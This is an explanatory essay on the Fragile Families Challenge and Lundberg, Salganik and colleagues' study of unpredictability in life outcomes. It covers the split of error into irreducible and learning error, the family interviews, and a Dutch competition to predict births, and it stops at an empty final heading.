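# Lundberg, Salganik and coauthors on why life outcomes are hard to predict

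## The Fragile Families Challenge and the two components of prediction error

A life outcome prediction uses information about a person's past to forecast what will happen to them later. Doctors make such predictions about patients, banks make them about borrowers, and judges predict whether defendants will appear at trial. People are increasingly interested in using algorithms trained on large datasets for this, although the predictions can be very inaccurate whether people or algorithms make them. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) asked where these errors come from.

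Lundberg, Salganik and their coauthors published their article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2024. Ian Lundberg, the first author, worked in information science at Cornell University. Matthew Salganik, the senior author, and Kathryn Edin are sociologists at Princeton University. There were five other coauthors. The team studied one outcome, children's school grades at age 15. In an earlier project, the Fragile Families Challenge, hundreds of researchers had tried to predict those grades from the same data, and none had done so accurately. The team built on that project by interviewing 40 of the families, many of them chosen because the best model had been far wrong about the child, and by using a standard result in statistics to separate the prediction error into two components.

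### The cohort study and the Challenge

The data come from the Future of Families and Child Wellbeing Study, formerly the Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study, which Princeton and Columbia run. The sample is 4,898 children born in 20 large US cities between 1998 and 2000, according to the University of Michigan's *Future of Families and Child Wellbeing Study* page. The founders wanted to learn about unmarried parents, especially fathers, and how their children fared. The sample includes many Black, Hispanic and low-income families. Interviewers spoke to the parents around the time of the birth and returned when the children were about 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. Another round, at age 22, ran from October 2020 to January 2024, according to Columbia University's *Young Adults Series*, and a round at age 27 is planned.

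By the age-9 round, interviewers were questioning the mother, the father, the child, the child's teacher and the main caregiver if that was someone other than a parent. On home visits at ages 3, 5 and 9, they also gave the child vocabulary and other tests, measured height and weight, and made notes on the home and neighbourhood. Social scientists designed this data collection for research, whereas tax files and phone records are created for other purposes and only later used for prediction.

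Salganik, Lundberg, Alexander Kindel and Sara McLanahan, a principal investigator of the cohort study since the late 1990s, organised the Challenge. Interviewers had already collected the age-15 data, but outside researchers could not yet see them, so the organisers could release part of the new data and keep the rest for scoring. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe the design, which machine learning researchers call the common task method, in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. Everybody predicts the same outcomes from the same data, and the organisers apply one error measure to cases that the participants have never seen. If a single team predicts poorly, its methods may be to blame, but that explanation is much less plausible when a large and varied group of participants does so.

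The organisers chose six outcomes from the 1,617 variables recorded at age 15. Two were the child's grade point average (GPA) and grit, measured on a short scale of perseverance. The other four were the household's material hardship, whether it was evicted, whether the main caregiver was laid off, and whether the caregiver took part in job training. To predict these outcomes, participants could use 12,942 variables, called features, collected on 4,242 families from the child's birth to age 9. The organisers left out genetic and geographic information to protect privacy. About 73% of the feature values were missing, many because a family had missed an interview or a question did not apply to it.

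The organisers gave participants the outcomes of 2,121 families for training models, used 530 families for instant feedback on a public leaderboard, and kept 1,591 as a holdout set whose outcomes no participant could see (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues 2023, *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, the preprint of the 2024 article). Some outcomes were missing, so GPA was available for 1,165 training cases and 886 holdout cases. Participants thus knew how half of the children had turned out at 15 and had to fill in the outcomes of the rest. Salganik and colleagues note that forecasting the age-15 outcomes from the earlier data alone would have been harder.

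The Challenge ran from 5 March to 1 August 2017. The organisers received 457 applications, and 160 teams submitted valid predictions. The teams' methods ranged from ordinary regression to neural networks and ensembles of models.

### What the 160 teams achieved

The organisers reported performance as R² on the holdout set:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the actual outcome of holdout case i, ŷᵢ is the prediction for it, and ȳ is the average outcome in the training data. The fraction compares the model's squared error with that of a baseline that always predicts the training average. Perfect prediction scores 1 and the baseline scores 0. A model that does worse than the baseline gets a negative score, which has no lower bound.

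Salganik and colleagues report best scores of 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for GPA, 0.06 for grit, 0.05 for eviction, 0.05 for job training and 0.03 for layoff. Even these scores are slightly inflated, because the organisers used the same holdout set to pick the winners and to score them, though they judged the bias to be small.

The best of 160 models scored 0.19 for GPA, which means its squared error was 81% of the baseline's. Squaring exaggerates the improvement, because the square root of 0.81 is 0.90 and the typical (root mean square) error was therefore only about 10% smaller. GPA in this study runs from 1.00 to 4.00. Guessing the average for every child gives a mean squared error of 0.425, or a typical error of about 0.65 grade points, and the best model reduced this to about 0.59.

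Most of that modest gain was available without machine learning. The organisers had built a simple benchmark, a linear or logistic regression with four variables picked by a domain expert: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education, all recorded at the birth, and the outcome itself or a close proxy for it at age 9. The winning entries could draw on thousands of variables but predicted only somewhat better than this benchmark, and many of the other entries predicted worse. Salganik had expected far more. In the interview *Prediction, Machine Learning, and Individual Lives* (Salganik, Maffeo and Rudin, 2020), he recalled being "really, really surprised" by the results and said he must previously have thought of machine learning as a kind of magic.

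The teams also, unexpectedly, made much the same predictions despite using very different methods. For every outcome, the two most dissimilar submissions were closer to each other than the best submission was to the truth. Nearly every team predicted the same children well and the same children badly, so the size of an error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the technique. The sociologist Filiz Garip, in *What failure to predict life outcomes can teach us* (2020), a commentary published alongside the results, took this as a reason to suspect the data as much as the methods. She suggested that the surveys might miss things that are essential to some families.

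The children whom all the teams got wrong tended to have unusually high or low GPAs. This pattern follows partly from the models' low predictive accuracy. Models with little useful information make predictions near the average, so they will be far off for a child at either end of the scale.

*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (2026), a later study of the same cohort, reports a median R² of 0.03 across hundreds of outcomes. For outcomes that were also in the Challenge, its results are close to those of the winners. The choice of six outcomes therefore does not explain the poor predictions in the Challenge. But all these figures come from one cohort and one body of survey data, and the Challenge organisers warned that predictability probably varies with the outcome, the population, the data source and how far ahead the outcome is.

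By 2020, researchers had published more than 750 journal articles from this cohort study, and Salganik and colleagues saw a tension between the understanding these articles seemed to show and the failure to predict. One resolution they offered was that existing knowledge is correct but incomplete, because it lacks a theory of why such outcomes should be hard to predict. Meteorologists have such a theory for the weather, and the 2024 article is an attempt to begin one for human lives.

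### The three elements of a prediction task

To explain a prediction error, one must first specify the task exactly. Lundberg and colleagues define a life outcome prediction task by three elements.

- **Features.** A set of facts measured about a person and their surroundings during some window of time. In the GPA task these are the 12,942 variables from birth to age 9.
- **An outcome.** Something measured after that window has closed. Here it is the average of the child's self-reported grades in English, history, math and science at age 15.
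- **A process that yields the training sample.** This covers both the way of sampling and the number of cases, and in the GPA task it produced the 2,121 training families.

The time between the last measurement of the features and the measurement of the outcome is the time horizon, six years in this case.

Lundberg and colleagues deliberately leave the method of prediction off the list. They call it the learning approach and define it broadly enough to include a neural network, a caseworker's judgement or a mixture of both. All 160 teams therefore faced the same task with different learning approaches. Adding a question to the age-9 survey, or predicting grades at age 10 instead of age 15, would change the task.

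Much of the argument depends on the idea of observationally identical people, who have the same value on every feature in the task. Two such people may differ in ways that nobody recorded, but a fixed prediction rule receives the same input for both and must return the same output. Suppose the only feature was whether a child's parents were married at the birth. Any rule could then make just two predictions, one for all the children of married parents and one for all the rest. To minimize squared error, it would predict the average GPA in each group. Adding features makes the groups smaller and more numerous, but the best prediction is still the group average. Predicting an individual's outcome under squared error therefore means estimating the average outcome among the people observationally identical to that individual.

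### Splitting the error

Seen this way, a prediction can miss for two reasons. The child's outcome may lie far from the average of the child's group, and the prediction may lie far from that same average. Write Y for the outcome, X for the full set of feature values, f(X) for the model's prediction, and E(Y|X) for the true average outcome among people with feature values X. The expected squared error is then

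E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y|X)] + E[(f(X) − E(Y|X))²]

Lundberg and colleagues call the first term on the right irreducible error. It is the variance of outcomes among people with the same observed features, averaged over all such groups. It does not include the prediction f(X), so changing the method cannot affect it. The other term, learning error, is the average squared gap between the model's prediction and the true group mean. It depends on both the task and the learning approach. Irreducible error is irreducible only for a given task, and a different task, such as one with better features, may have less of it. Whether "irreducible" is the right word for such a quantity is disputed.

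The formula is not new. The 2023 preprint describes it as well known, and statisticians often carry it further by dividing learning error into bias and variance. Lundberg and colleagues give a full derivation in the preprint's appendix, and it takes only a few lines. Start with the error for one person, then subtract the group mean and add it back, which changes nothing:

Y − f(X) = [Y − E(Y|X)] + [E(Y|X) − f(X)]

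The first bracket is the person's distance from the group mean. The second is the distance from the model's prediction to the group mean. Squaring the sum gives the square of each bracket plus a cross term:

2 × [Y − E(Y|X)] × [E(Y|X) − f(X)]

Averaged over everyone, the two squares are the irreducible error and the learning error, so we only need to show that the cross term averages to zero. Within a group of observationally identical people, everyone has the same prediction and the same group mean, so the second bracket is a constant and can come outside the average. This leaves the group average of Y − E(Y|X), which is zero because deviations from a mean average to zero. The cross term therefore averages to zero in every group, and so it does overall.

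The argument requires that the person's outcome was not used to fit the model. Fitting tends to pull a model's predictions towards the outcomes in its training data, so for those cases the two brackets are related and the cross term need not vanish. Holdout outcomes are not used in fitting, which is another reason to score models on the holdout set.

Suppose a group of observationally identical children has only four members, with GPAs of 2.0, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.0. The true group mean is 3.0, but a model predicts 3.2 for each child.

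| Child's GPA | Squared distance from group mean (3.0) | Squared gap between prediction and group mean | Cross term | Squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.04 | +0.40 | 1.44 |
| 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.04 | +0.20 | 0.49 |
| 3.5 | 0.25 | 0.04 | −0.20 | 0.09 |
| 4.0 | 1.00 | 0.04 | −0.40 | 0.64 |
| **Average** | **0.625** | **0.04** | **0** | **0.665** |

The total error of 0.665 is the sum of an irreducible error of 0.625 and a learning error of 0.04. A model with no learning error would predict the group mean, 3.0, and still have an average squared error of 0.625. Learning error raises the average, but it can bring a particular prediction closer to the truth. For the two children with high grades, the flawed model's prediction of 3.2 is more accurate than 3.0.

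### What the score does not settle

The residual is the actual outcome minus the predicted one. For the child with a GPA of 4.0, it is +0.8, which is the sum of +1.0, because the child did better than the group mean of 3.0, and −0.2, because the model's prediction was too high for the group. If the group mean were 3.7, the same child with the same prediction would still have a residual of +0.8, but it would be made up of +0.3 and +0.5, and most of the error would come from the model. Nobody can therefore divide one child's residual between the two sources without knowing the true group mean.

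This matters for the interviews because the team picked many of its families by the size of the residual. Lundberg and colleagues treat the best Challenge model as a useful approximation to the best predictions possible with the expertise of the time. That is a sensible way to find informative cases, but it doesn't show that the model's predictions were close to the true group means. A better model might have accurately predicted the outcome of a child with a large residual.

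The same difficulty applies to the task as a whole. With a baseline error of 0.425, the best GPA score of 0.19 implies a total mean squared error of about 0.344. Irreducible error and learning error must add up to this figure, but many pairs of numbers do. To take two invented examples, if irreducible error were 0.30 and learning error 0.044, a perfect learner could raise the score only to about 0.29. If irreducible error were 0.044 and learning error 0.30, a perfect learner would reach about 0.90, and the low score in the Challenge would be due more to method and sample size than to any limit set by the data. The agreement among the 160 teams is not evidence for either split, because all the teams learned from the same training families and could all have missed the same pattern.

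Lundberg and colleagues do not estimate the division, but they recommend that future studies try to, which they say is possible in at least some settings. In support they cite, among other work, a paper by Fudenberg, Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan, an earlier version of which is *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019). The paper proposes judging a model by the share of the achievable reduction in error that the model achieves. On that measure, the best GPA model would be about 65% complete under the first invented division above and about 21% under the second.

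Computing such a share requires knowing the irreducible error, and estimating that directly takes a lot of data. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) explains that when a dataset has enough observations for each distinct combination of feature values, a researcher can use a lookup table that predicts the average outcome for each combination. The remaining error approximates the lowest error any rule could achieve. This works for problems with few features and many repeated cases, but the Challenge data have 12,942 features and only 4,242 families. It is unlikely that any two children had the same values on every feature, let alone enough children to give a reliable average.

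## What interviews with 40 families found about wrong predictions

The Challenge data are too sparse to estimate irreducible error directly, so Lundberg, Salganik and their coauthors interviewed families to look for its causes. An interview might reveal something that probably affected a child's grades but was not included in the features. Other children with the same features may then have had quite different grades, and that difference is irreducible error.

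### Choosing the families

According to the preprint's appendix, Lundberg and colleagues drew the sample from holdout children, whose outcomes had not been used to fit the model. They kept those who were born in three of the study's cities and had reported their grades at 15. Within each city, they sorted the children by the GPA that the best Challenge model had predicted and split them into equal thirds. This gave nine groups and ensured that the interviews would cover low, middling and high predictions.

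The team selected the children with the most positive and most negative residuals in each group, 18 in all. It then split the rest of each group into thirds by residual and drew one family at random from each third, which added 27 families. Each random draw picked one family out of six to nine, so the 45 selected families came from a pool of roughly 180 to 260.

The team wanted the extreme cases because a child whose outcome the best model predicted badly may reveal the most about the sources of error. The randomly chosen cases protect against misreading the extreme ones. An interviewer who met only outliers might hear about a divorce in most of the families and blame the divorces for the errors, without learning that many accurately predicted children had also been through one. The team used three cities in the hope of noticing structural forces that families might not be aware of. Parents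 may not think to mention something that is the same for everyone in their city, but researchers can notice it by comparing cities.

Seven of the 45 families did not take part. Two refused, three never settled on a time, and the team could not reach the other two. The team had time and money for only two replacements, which brought the total to 40. Of the 18 extreme families, 16 took part. The five unreplaced families all had residuals in the middle or lower part of their groups, so the sample slightly under-represents children who did worse than predicted. Lundberg and colleagues expect this to have only minor implications, which is reasonable when the aim is to find kinds of cause, though it would matter more if they had tried to count how often each kind occurs.

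### Conducting the interviews

Sixteen researchers held 114 interviews, 66 of them with 39 young adults and 48 with 34 primary caregivers. In 33 of the 40 families, they therefore interviewed both the young adult and a caregiver. They spoke to them separately, according to *The unpredictability of life outcomes* (Salganik and Edin, 2024), a set of slides for the advisory council of the US child health institute that helps fund the cohort study.

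Each interview covered the young person's life from birth, focusing on ages 9 to 15. The interviewer drew a timeline of every home and school since first grade, then asked about ordinary school days, family, friends, work, trouble with the police, religion and mental health. Open questions let families raise things that a survey's designers had not thought to ask about.

Two researchers attended every interview. The lead interviewer did not know the child's residual or anything from the age-15 survey, including the GPA. The second interviewer did, and asked follow-up questions at the end. Lundberg and colleagues worried that if the lead interviewer knew the outcome, the interviews would be circular, justifying known outcomes without helping the researchers understand other families. An interviewer who knows that a child did badly may keep probing until something bad turns up, and could find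 something bad in most childhoods. But they also saw that an interviewer who didn't know the outcome might miss an important remark, which the second interviewer could then follow up.

This protection is only partial. The guide tells the lead interviewer to ask about high school grades, and the answers would soon give the interviewer a rough idea of how the child had done, though not of what the model had predicted. Lundberg and colleagues also don't describe any blinding in the analysis. For each family, several researchers worked through a set of questions alone and then discussed the case together. The three sources of irreducible error were identified in these discussions. Lundberg and colleagues illustrate them with four children, all under pseudonyms. Bella's GPA figures come from the slides.

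| Child | Predicted GPA | Actual GPA | Residual | Circumstance absent from the features | Source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bella | 3.06 | 1.50 | −1.56 | Father's death, mother's depression | Event after age 9 |
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | −1.40 | A term of online school in the basement | Event after age 9 |
| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | +0.71 | Help from relatives and a neighbour | Unmeasured feature |
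| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | −1.46 | How bad things were with her mother | Imperfectly measured feature |

Three of these residuals are more than twice the best model's typical error of about 0.59 grade points.

### Events after age 9

Bella's parents had both finished high school, married soon after she was born and had steady jobs. Her mother remembered a friendly child who went to school and played. After the age-9 survey, Bella's father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Her mother "was in her own world", in the words Salganik and Edin quote, and Bella and her brother were in theirs. Bella got into fights at school, fell behind in class and eventually dropped out.

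Lundberg and colleagues use the term "consequential intervening events" for such events, which happen after researchers have measured the features and change the outcome. The team describes the missing features as unmeasurable, but this is true only for the task as defined, since a survey at age 14 could have recorded the death. The earlier features may also help predict such events. If a father is seriously ill when his child is 9, he is more likely to die before the child is 15, and the average outcome among children with that feature already reflects the risk. The irreducible error comes from the remaining difference in outcomes between children whose fathers die and otherwise identical children whose fathers live.

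Charles's event was much smaller. He attended an online charter school and usually worked in the family dining room, where his parents could watch him. During the term when the survey recorded his grades, he worked in the basement, where he often played online video games instead. His mother eventually became concerned and stopped this. Charles recalled doing terribly in ninth grade and getting As in every other year. If he remembered correctly, a survey in a different year might have recorded a GPA close to 4.00, and the prediction of 3.15 would have been too low instead of too high.

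### Facts that nobody recorded

When Lola was young, her mother was involved in illegal activities that put the family at risk. Lola still made it to school because an elderly neighbour got her ready each morning. Her grandparents provided health insurance and an address that got her into a better school, and they later remodelled their basement so that she and her mother could move in. An aunt gave her mother a steady job in the family business. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that an algorithm might have better anticipated Lola's good grades if the survey had measured this support network.

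The case does not fit its category perfectly. Her mother's job with the aunt began in "recent years", probably too late for the age-9 survey to record. The cohort study's interviewers also asked mothers about their relations with extended kin and the support they got from family, though they may have missed the neighbour and the borrowed address.

An unmeasured fact adds much to irreducible error only if it matters for many children and the recorded features do not already capture it. If helpful grandparents were found mainly in higher-income families, for example, a model that used income would already capture part of their effect. Lundberg and colleagues looked for facts that met both conditions but did not find a small set that they think would have greatly improved the predictions. The unmeasured facts they found differed from family to family. One boy's landlord built a gym in the basement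 so that the boy could pursue his interest in fitness. Another boy was mentored by a wealthy family in a different state, whom he had met through a programme for urban youth in middle school, and so probably after the age-9 survey.

This negative result is important because, if the interviews had produced a short list of missing questions, the next survey could easily have included them. Interviews are good at finding causes that people notice and can talk about, but poor at finding differences in genes or in how strictly schools grade. With only about 13 families in each of three cities, they were also unlikely to reveal the influence of place. The interviews thus make it unlikely that the survey designers overlooked some common and obvious feature of family life, but a few powerful, less visible predictors could still exist.

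### Answers that recorded too little

The survey asked children at age 9 how close they felt to their mothers and offered four answers, from "extremely close" to "not very close". Hennessey, who later failed eighth grade, chose the lowest, but the relationship she described in the interview was far worse than "not very close". She and her mother fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out or called the police. Once, after her mother warned that she might not live long, Hennessey was too frightened to concentrate in class and ended up crying in the principal's office.

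Hennessey's answer was accurate, but the measurement was still imperfect because the scale had no option for anything worse. Lundberg and colleagues write that a trained model could not distinguish her from any other child who gave that answer. Strictly, this is true only if the model uses that question alone. Two children look identical in the full data only if they match on all 12,942 features, and other survey questions about discipline and stress at home might have set Hennessey apart. Some of the conflict may also have come after age 9, in which case a finer scale would not have recorded it and Hennessey's case would partly belong with Bella's.

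### Noise in the grades themselves

All three sources are problems with the features, but Charles's case suggests that the outcome can be a problem too. The survey recorded only the grades that children reported for their most recent grading period. If the aim is to know how well Charles did at school in his teens, grades from one bad term in a basement are a poor measure.

Such noise adds to irreducible error. Suppose a recorded GPA is the sum of a child's usual performance and a random deviation for that term, which is unrelated to the features or to usual performance. The variance in GPA among children with the same features is then the variance of their usual performance plus the variance of the deviations, and no model can remove the second part.

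Self-reporting also adds noise. *The Chicago School Readiness Project*, a long-term follow-up of an early childhood programme, found a correlation of 0.67 between the GPA that 172 adolescents reported and the GPA in district records. Squaring that correlation shows that even a straight-line prediction from a student's official GPA would have accounted for only 45% of the variance in self-reported GPA. The figure for the Challenge data may be better, because the Chicago students answered a single question about their overall grades, which is cruder than asking about four subjects. Still, the Chicago result suggests that the realistic maximum for the Challenge score, which was 0.19, is below 1.

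Yan and Rahal's (2024) *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* is a general critique of the fixed division of prediction error into reducible and irreducible parts. They treat mismeasurement of the outcome as a separate source of error, which researchers could reduce by measuring better. Lundberg and colleagues' framework allows for this, since they call their three sources of error non-exhaustive and the preprint lists the choice of outcome among the things that affect irreducible error. Averaging school records over several years would change the task, and it might make grades more predictable without adding features.

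### How much the stories explain

The four accounts are plausible, but they do not show that the events caused the grades. Lundberg and colleagues are mostly careful about this, writing that the events "may have caused" the outcomes to differ and that "perhaps" an algorithm would have done better with Lola's network. The young people were looking back over years and knew how school had turned out, and the questions encouraged them to connect their experiences to that result. The interview guide has the interviewer ask for a turning point in the person's life story. After asking about stress or sadness in middle and high school, the interviewer asks how this affected the person's ability to do well. These are ordinary ways to get people talking about their lives, but almost anyone asked such questions will offer turning points and explanations.

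The best check would be to look at children who had similar experiences and did about as well as predicted. The team interviewed some children whose predictions were close, but none of them is among the four published cases. Readers therefore cannot tell whether bereavement, bad terms and family conflict were less common among the well-predicted children.

In *School Outcomes Among Children Following Death of a Parent*, Liu, Grotta and colleagues (2022) used Swedish records to follow 908,064 children born between 1991 and 2000. After adjustment for family background, children whose father had died before they finished compulsory school, at 15 or 16, had grades 0.20 standard deviations lower on average. The gap shrank to 0.06 when the researchers compared children who had lost a parent by then with older siblings who had already finished school when the parent died. Bella's GPA was 1.56 points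 below the prediction, or about 2.4 standard deviations of GPA in the Challenge data. A father's death does not usually lower a child's grades by nearly this much, although Sweden is not urban America and an average can hide severe effects on some children. If it did lower Bella's this much, part of the reason must be what came with it, such as her mother's withdrawal, or something about Bella that made her more vulnerable.

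The interviews are much stronger as a way to discover possible causes. A large residual shows that a prediction was wrong but not why, and reanalyzing the same variables cannot reveal a fact that nobody recorded. One well-described case can at least show that a kind of cause is possible. Few researchers would have thought to ask which room a child did his schoolwork in. In *The Unpredictability of Life* (2024), a Nautilus magazine article, Ramina Sotoudeh, a Yale sociologist outside the team, called going back to the outliers "the really innovative part of the study". Yan and Rahal, who warn against concluding that life outcomes are unpredictable, find this use of interviews "immensely promising". Later researchers have taken up the general lesson more than the individual stories. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026), for example, cites the interviews for the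 importance of contingency, timing and local context.

These findings do not show how much each source contributes, and Lundberg and colleagues do not report how many of the 40 families fit each one. They could have made a rough estimate by giving more weight to the randomly drawn families, since they knew each family's chance of selection. However, families like Lola's and Hennessey's would have been hard to assign to a single source.

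Vivid cases are a poor guide to how much of the total prediction error such events explain. In the Swedish data, about 2.5% of the children lost a parent before they turned 17. On a scale from 0 to 320, the standard deviation of grades was 62.7 points in the whole cohort and 62.4 among the children who had not lost a parent, so leaving out the bereaved children would reduce the variance by only about 1%. A parent's death may have changed the course of Bella's life, but such deaths are too rare, and their average effect on grades is too small, to account for much of the total error. Intervening events could explain a large part of it only if there are a great many kinds of them, most of them probably closer in scale to Charles's term in the basement.

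## Whether more data or better algorithms would reduce the error

We can learn only about irreducible error from the interviews, because talking to a family cannot show how far a model's prediction was from the average outcome for children with the same features. For learning error, Lundberg and colleagues rely on an argument about numbers.

### Many features and few children

Even if each of the 12,942 features in the GPA task had only two possible values, there would be 2^12,942 possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Only 1,165 of the 2,121 families in the training set had a recorded GPA. For almost every combination, a model must therefore estimate the average outcome from children with different features, and the accuracy of that estimate depends on the model's assumptions about which differences matter.

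An expert could supply some of these assumptions. Lundberg and colleagues imagine one who narrows the features to 1,000 and rules out interactions among more than two at a time. This still leaves 1,000 separate effects and 499,500 pairwise interactions, for a total of 500,500 parameters, or more than 400 for each child with a recorded GPA. They think it unreasonable to expect machine learning to identify which of these are zero and estimate the rest precisely. An expert who could name a few decisive features would solve the problem, but they see no evidence that anyone understands the life course that well. Dropping features can also increase irreducible error.

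This argument shows that learning is hard, but learning error could still be small. A model can predict well without estimating every parameter precisely, and many methods shrink most parameters towards zero when data are scarce. A model that ignores the features and always predicts the overall average has a learning error equal to the variance of the true group averages, which is all the variation that the features could explain. If the features contain little information about grades, this variance is small, and so is the model's learning error.

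### Three meanings of "more data"

"More data" can mean more cases, more features or both, and Lundberg and colleagues point out that these have different effects. Adding cases reduces learning error but leaves irreducible error unchanged. More features reduce irreducible error but can increase learning error, because the number of possible combinations of features grows exponentially. With more of both, total error can rise or fall, depending on whether there are enough new cases to learn how the new features relate to the outcome.

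The earlier example of four observationally identical children, with GPAs of 2.0, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.0 and a prediction of 3.2 for each, shows why a new feature can increase learning error. Irreducible error was 0.625 and learning error was 0.04. Suppose a new survey question separates the two children with low grades from the two with high grades. The group averages are now 2.25 and 3.75, and irreducible error falls to 0.0625. But if the model does not use the question and still predicts 3.2 for everyone, learning error rises to 0.6025 and the total remains 0.665. The new feature has only turned irreducible error into learning error, which the model can remove if it has enough cases to learn from. With too few cases, it may fit chance patterns in the new feature and predict worse than before.

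Lundberg and colleagues speculate that predictability will usually be low for tasks that use longitudinal surveys. They allow for exceptions when the prediction covers a very short period, such as a day, or when a few features largely determine the outcome, as when it closely follows its own earlier values. Administrative data from governments and companies can cover many more people but may contain less useful features. They regard how well such data can predict outcomes as an open empirical question.

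### Predicting births in the Netherlands

A Dutch competition has since provided evidence on that question. Using data up to 2020, 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, including Salganik, describe the competition in *Births are difficult to predict* (2026).

All the teams could use the LISS panel, a national household survey. It had more than 30,000 variables, including whether and when people intended to have children, but only 987 training cases with a known outcome. Twelve teams also used register data, which are government administrative records on the whole population. These provided about 4 million training cases, with details of income, jobs, education, addresses and family ties, but nothing on people's intentions.

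Sivak and colleagues scored the predictions with F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of people predicted to have a child who did have one. Recall is the share of people who had a child whom the model correctly identified. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. The best survey model had a precision of 91% and a recall of 66%, for an F1 of 0.76. The best register model had a precision of 55% and a recall of 64%, for an F1 of 0.59.

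| Method | Survey F1 | Register F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple demographic model | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Predicting a child for everyone | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Stated intentions alone | 0.64 | not available |
| Fine-tuned language model | not entered | 0.57 |
| Best model | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Simulated ceiling | 0.86–0.94 | 0.88–0.96 |

Predicting a child for everyone gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the birth rate, which together determine the F1 score. The resulting scores are higher than those of the demographic model, which predicted a child only when it put the probability above 50%. The best models scored three times as high as the demographic model, but this ratio exaggerates how much they had learned, because several teams chose their thresholds to maximise F1.

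The survey and register scores are also not directly comparable, because 22% of people in the survey sample had a child, against 15% in the registers, and a higher birth rate tends to raise F1. Sivak and colleagues used the registers to fill in missing outcomes for survey members in the training set, which lowered the birth rate there to 15% and the survey score to 0.68. When they also removed parents from the holdout set to match the register rate, the score fell to 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.69), which is not clearly better than the register score of 0.59. In a fairer test, they applied both models to the same people, the survey's holdout set, and the register model had the larger mean squared error despite having about 4,000 times as many training cases.

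The extra cases helped up to a point. The best register model scored only 0.50 when Sivak and colleagues trained it on a sample as small as the survey's, but it gained little beyond about 100,000 cases. The survey model's learning curve flattened at around 1,000 cases, although they could extend it only to 1,688. A flat curve shows that this model, with these features, has little more to gain from extra cases. Learning error could still be large, because a model that cannot represent the true pattern also stops improving.

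The survey's main advantage was the question about intentions. A logistic regression that used only this question scored 0.64, and 62% of the submitted survey models did no better. Two of the strongest models performed substantially worse when Sivak and colleagues retrained them without the intentions data. In Lundberg and colleagues' terms, data on intentions reduce irreducible error, which millions of extra cases cannot do. Adding the register model's predictions to the survey model also raised its score from 0.63 to 0.68 in a comparison limited to people with both kinds of data.

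### A ceiling from the biology of reproduction

Sivak and colleagues also estimated how accurate predictions could be if chance in conception and pregnancy were the only obstacle. They simulated a population by repeatedly drawing from 1,231 women in the survey and copying each woman's age, partnership status and intention to have a child within three years. They also gave each simulated woman a monthly chance of conceiving and an age of sterility, both drawn at random from distributions in reproductive research.

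In the simulation, people who had a partner and intended to have a child tried to conceive continuously for three years, and the probability that a conception led to a live birth depended on age. People without a partner had no children. Those with a partner but no intention to have a child had children only through contraceptive failure, which occurred at random. Sivak and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression to predict the simulated births from age, partnership and intention. Only these three variables and chance affected the outcomes, so the team treats the model's F1 as an upper limit.

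The ceiling depends heavily on the share of births that result from contraceptive failure. At 1%, the ceiling is 0.94 for the survey and 0.96 for the registers. At 17%, the estimated share of Dutch births that are unplanned, it is 0.86 for the survey and 0.88 for the registers. The true share is probably lower than 17%, because some unplanned births occur when people use contraception incorrectly or not at all, and those may be partly predictable.

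For the survey, the ceiling model's recall is 99% under the lower assumption and 83% under the higher one. Together with the F1 scores, these figures imply a precision of about 90% in both cases. The best survey model has already reached that precision. It falls short of the ceiling mostly in recall, since it missed about a third of the people who had a child.

The ceiling could be wrong in either direction. The simulated people have definite intentions, never change their minds, share their intentions with their partners and start trying at once. Real people are less predictable, so Sivak and colleagues think the true limit is probably lower. But the simulation also treats differences in fertility between people of the same age as luck, although genetic or health data might predict some of them. The ceiling also applies to an imaginary task in which everyone's intentions are fixed and perfectly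 known. In the actual survey task, separations and changes of mind add irreducible error, so the gap between 0.76 and the ceiling does not measure learning error.

### Hundreds of outcomes in the original cohort

Births are a single outcome in one country. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (2026), Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, again including Salganik, predicted 484 outcomes at age 15 in the Fragile Families cohort. The median R² of 0.03 mentioned earlier comes from this study. For each outcome they trained up to 15,160 models, combining different ways of preparing the data and selecting features with 17 types of model. They chose the best model on one part of the data and scored it on another, which avoids the slight inflation in the Challenge scores.

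For 31% of outcomes, the winner did no better than guessing the average. Cantrell and colleagues also compared the winner with a simple benchmark, a regression on the one feature most strongly associated with the outcome. They defined skill as the winner's R² minus the benchmark's. The median skill was 0.01. Even in the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the median skill was only 0.06.

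The highest scores were for outcomes that tend to persist, as Lundberg and colleagues' exceptions would suggest. They included whether the child's biological parents were married to each other (0.63), the child's height (0.62) and body mass index (0.59), and household income (0.53). A simple model predicted height about as well as the winning model did. The benchmark, which used only the child's sex, scored 0.33, but when Cantrell and colleagues added the child's height percentile at age 9, the score rose to 0.62, the same as the winner's. For self-reported height, the two-feature model scored 0.58 and the winner 0.61.

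The models' skill may be low because the survey contains little useful information beyond the most obvious predictor, or because there were too few families to learn the rest. Cantrell and colleagues had used only half of the data, 2,121 families, and reserved the other half for a final check. Their procedure also selected at most 50 features for each model, ranked by how strongly each was associated with the outcome on its own, so it could have discarded features that matter only in combination.

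### Language models and other newer methods

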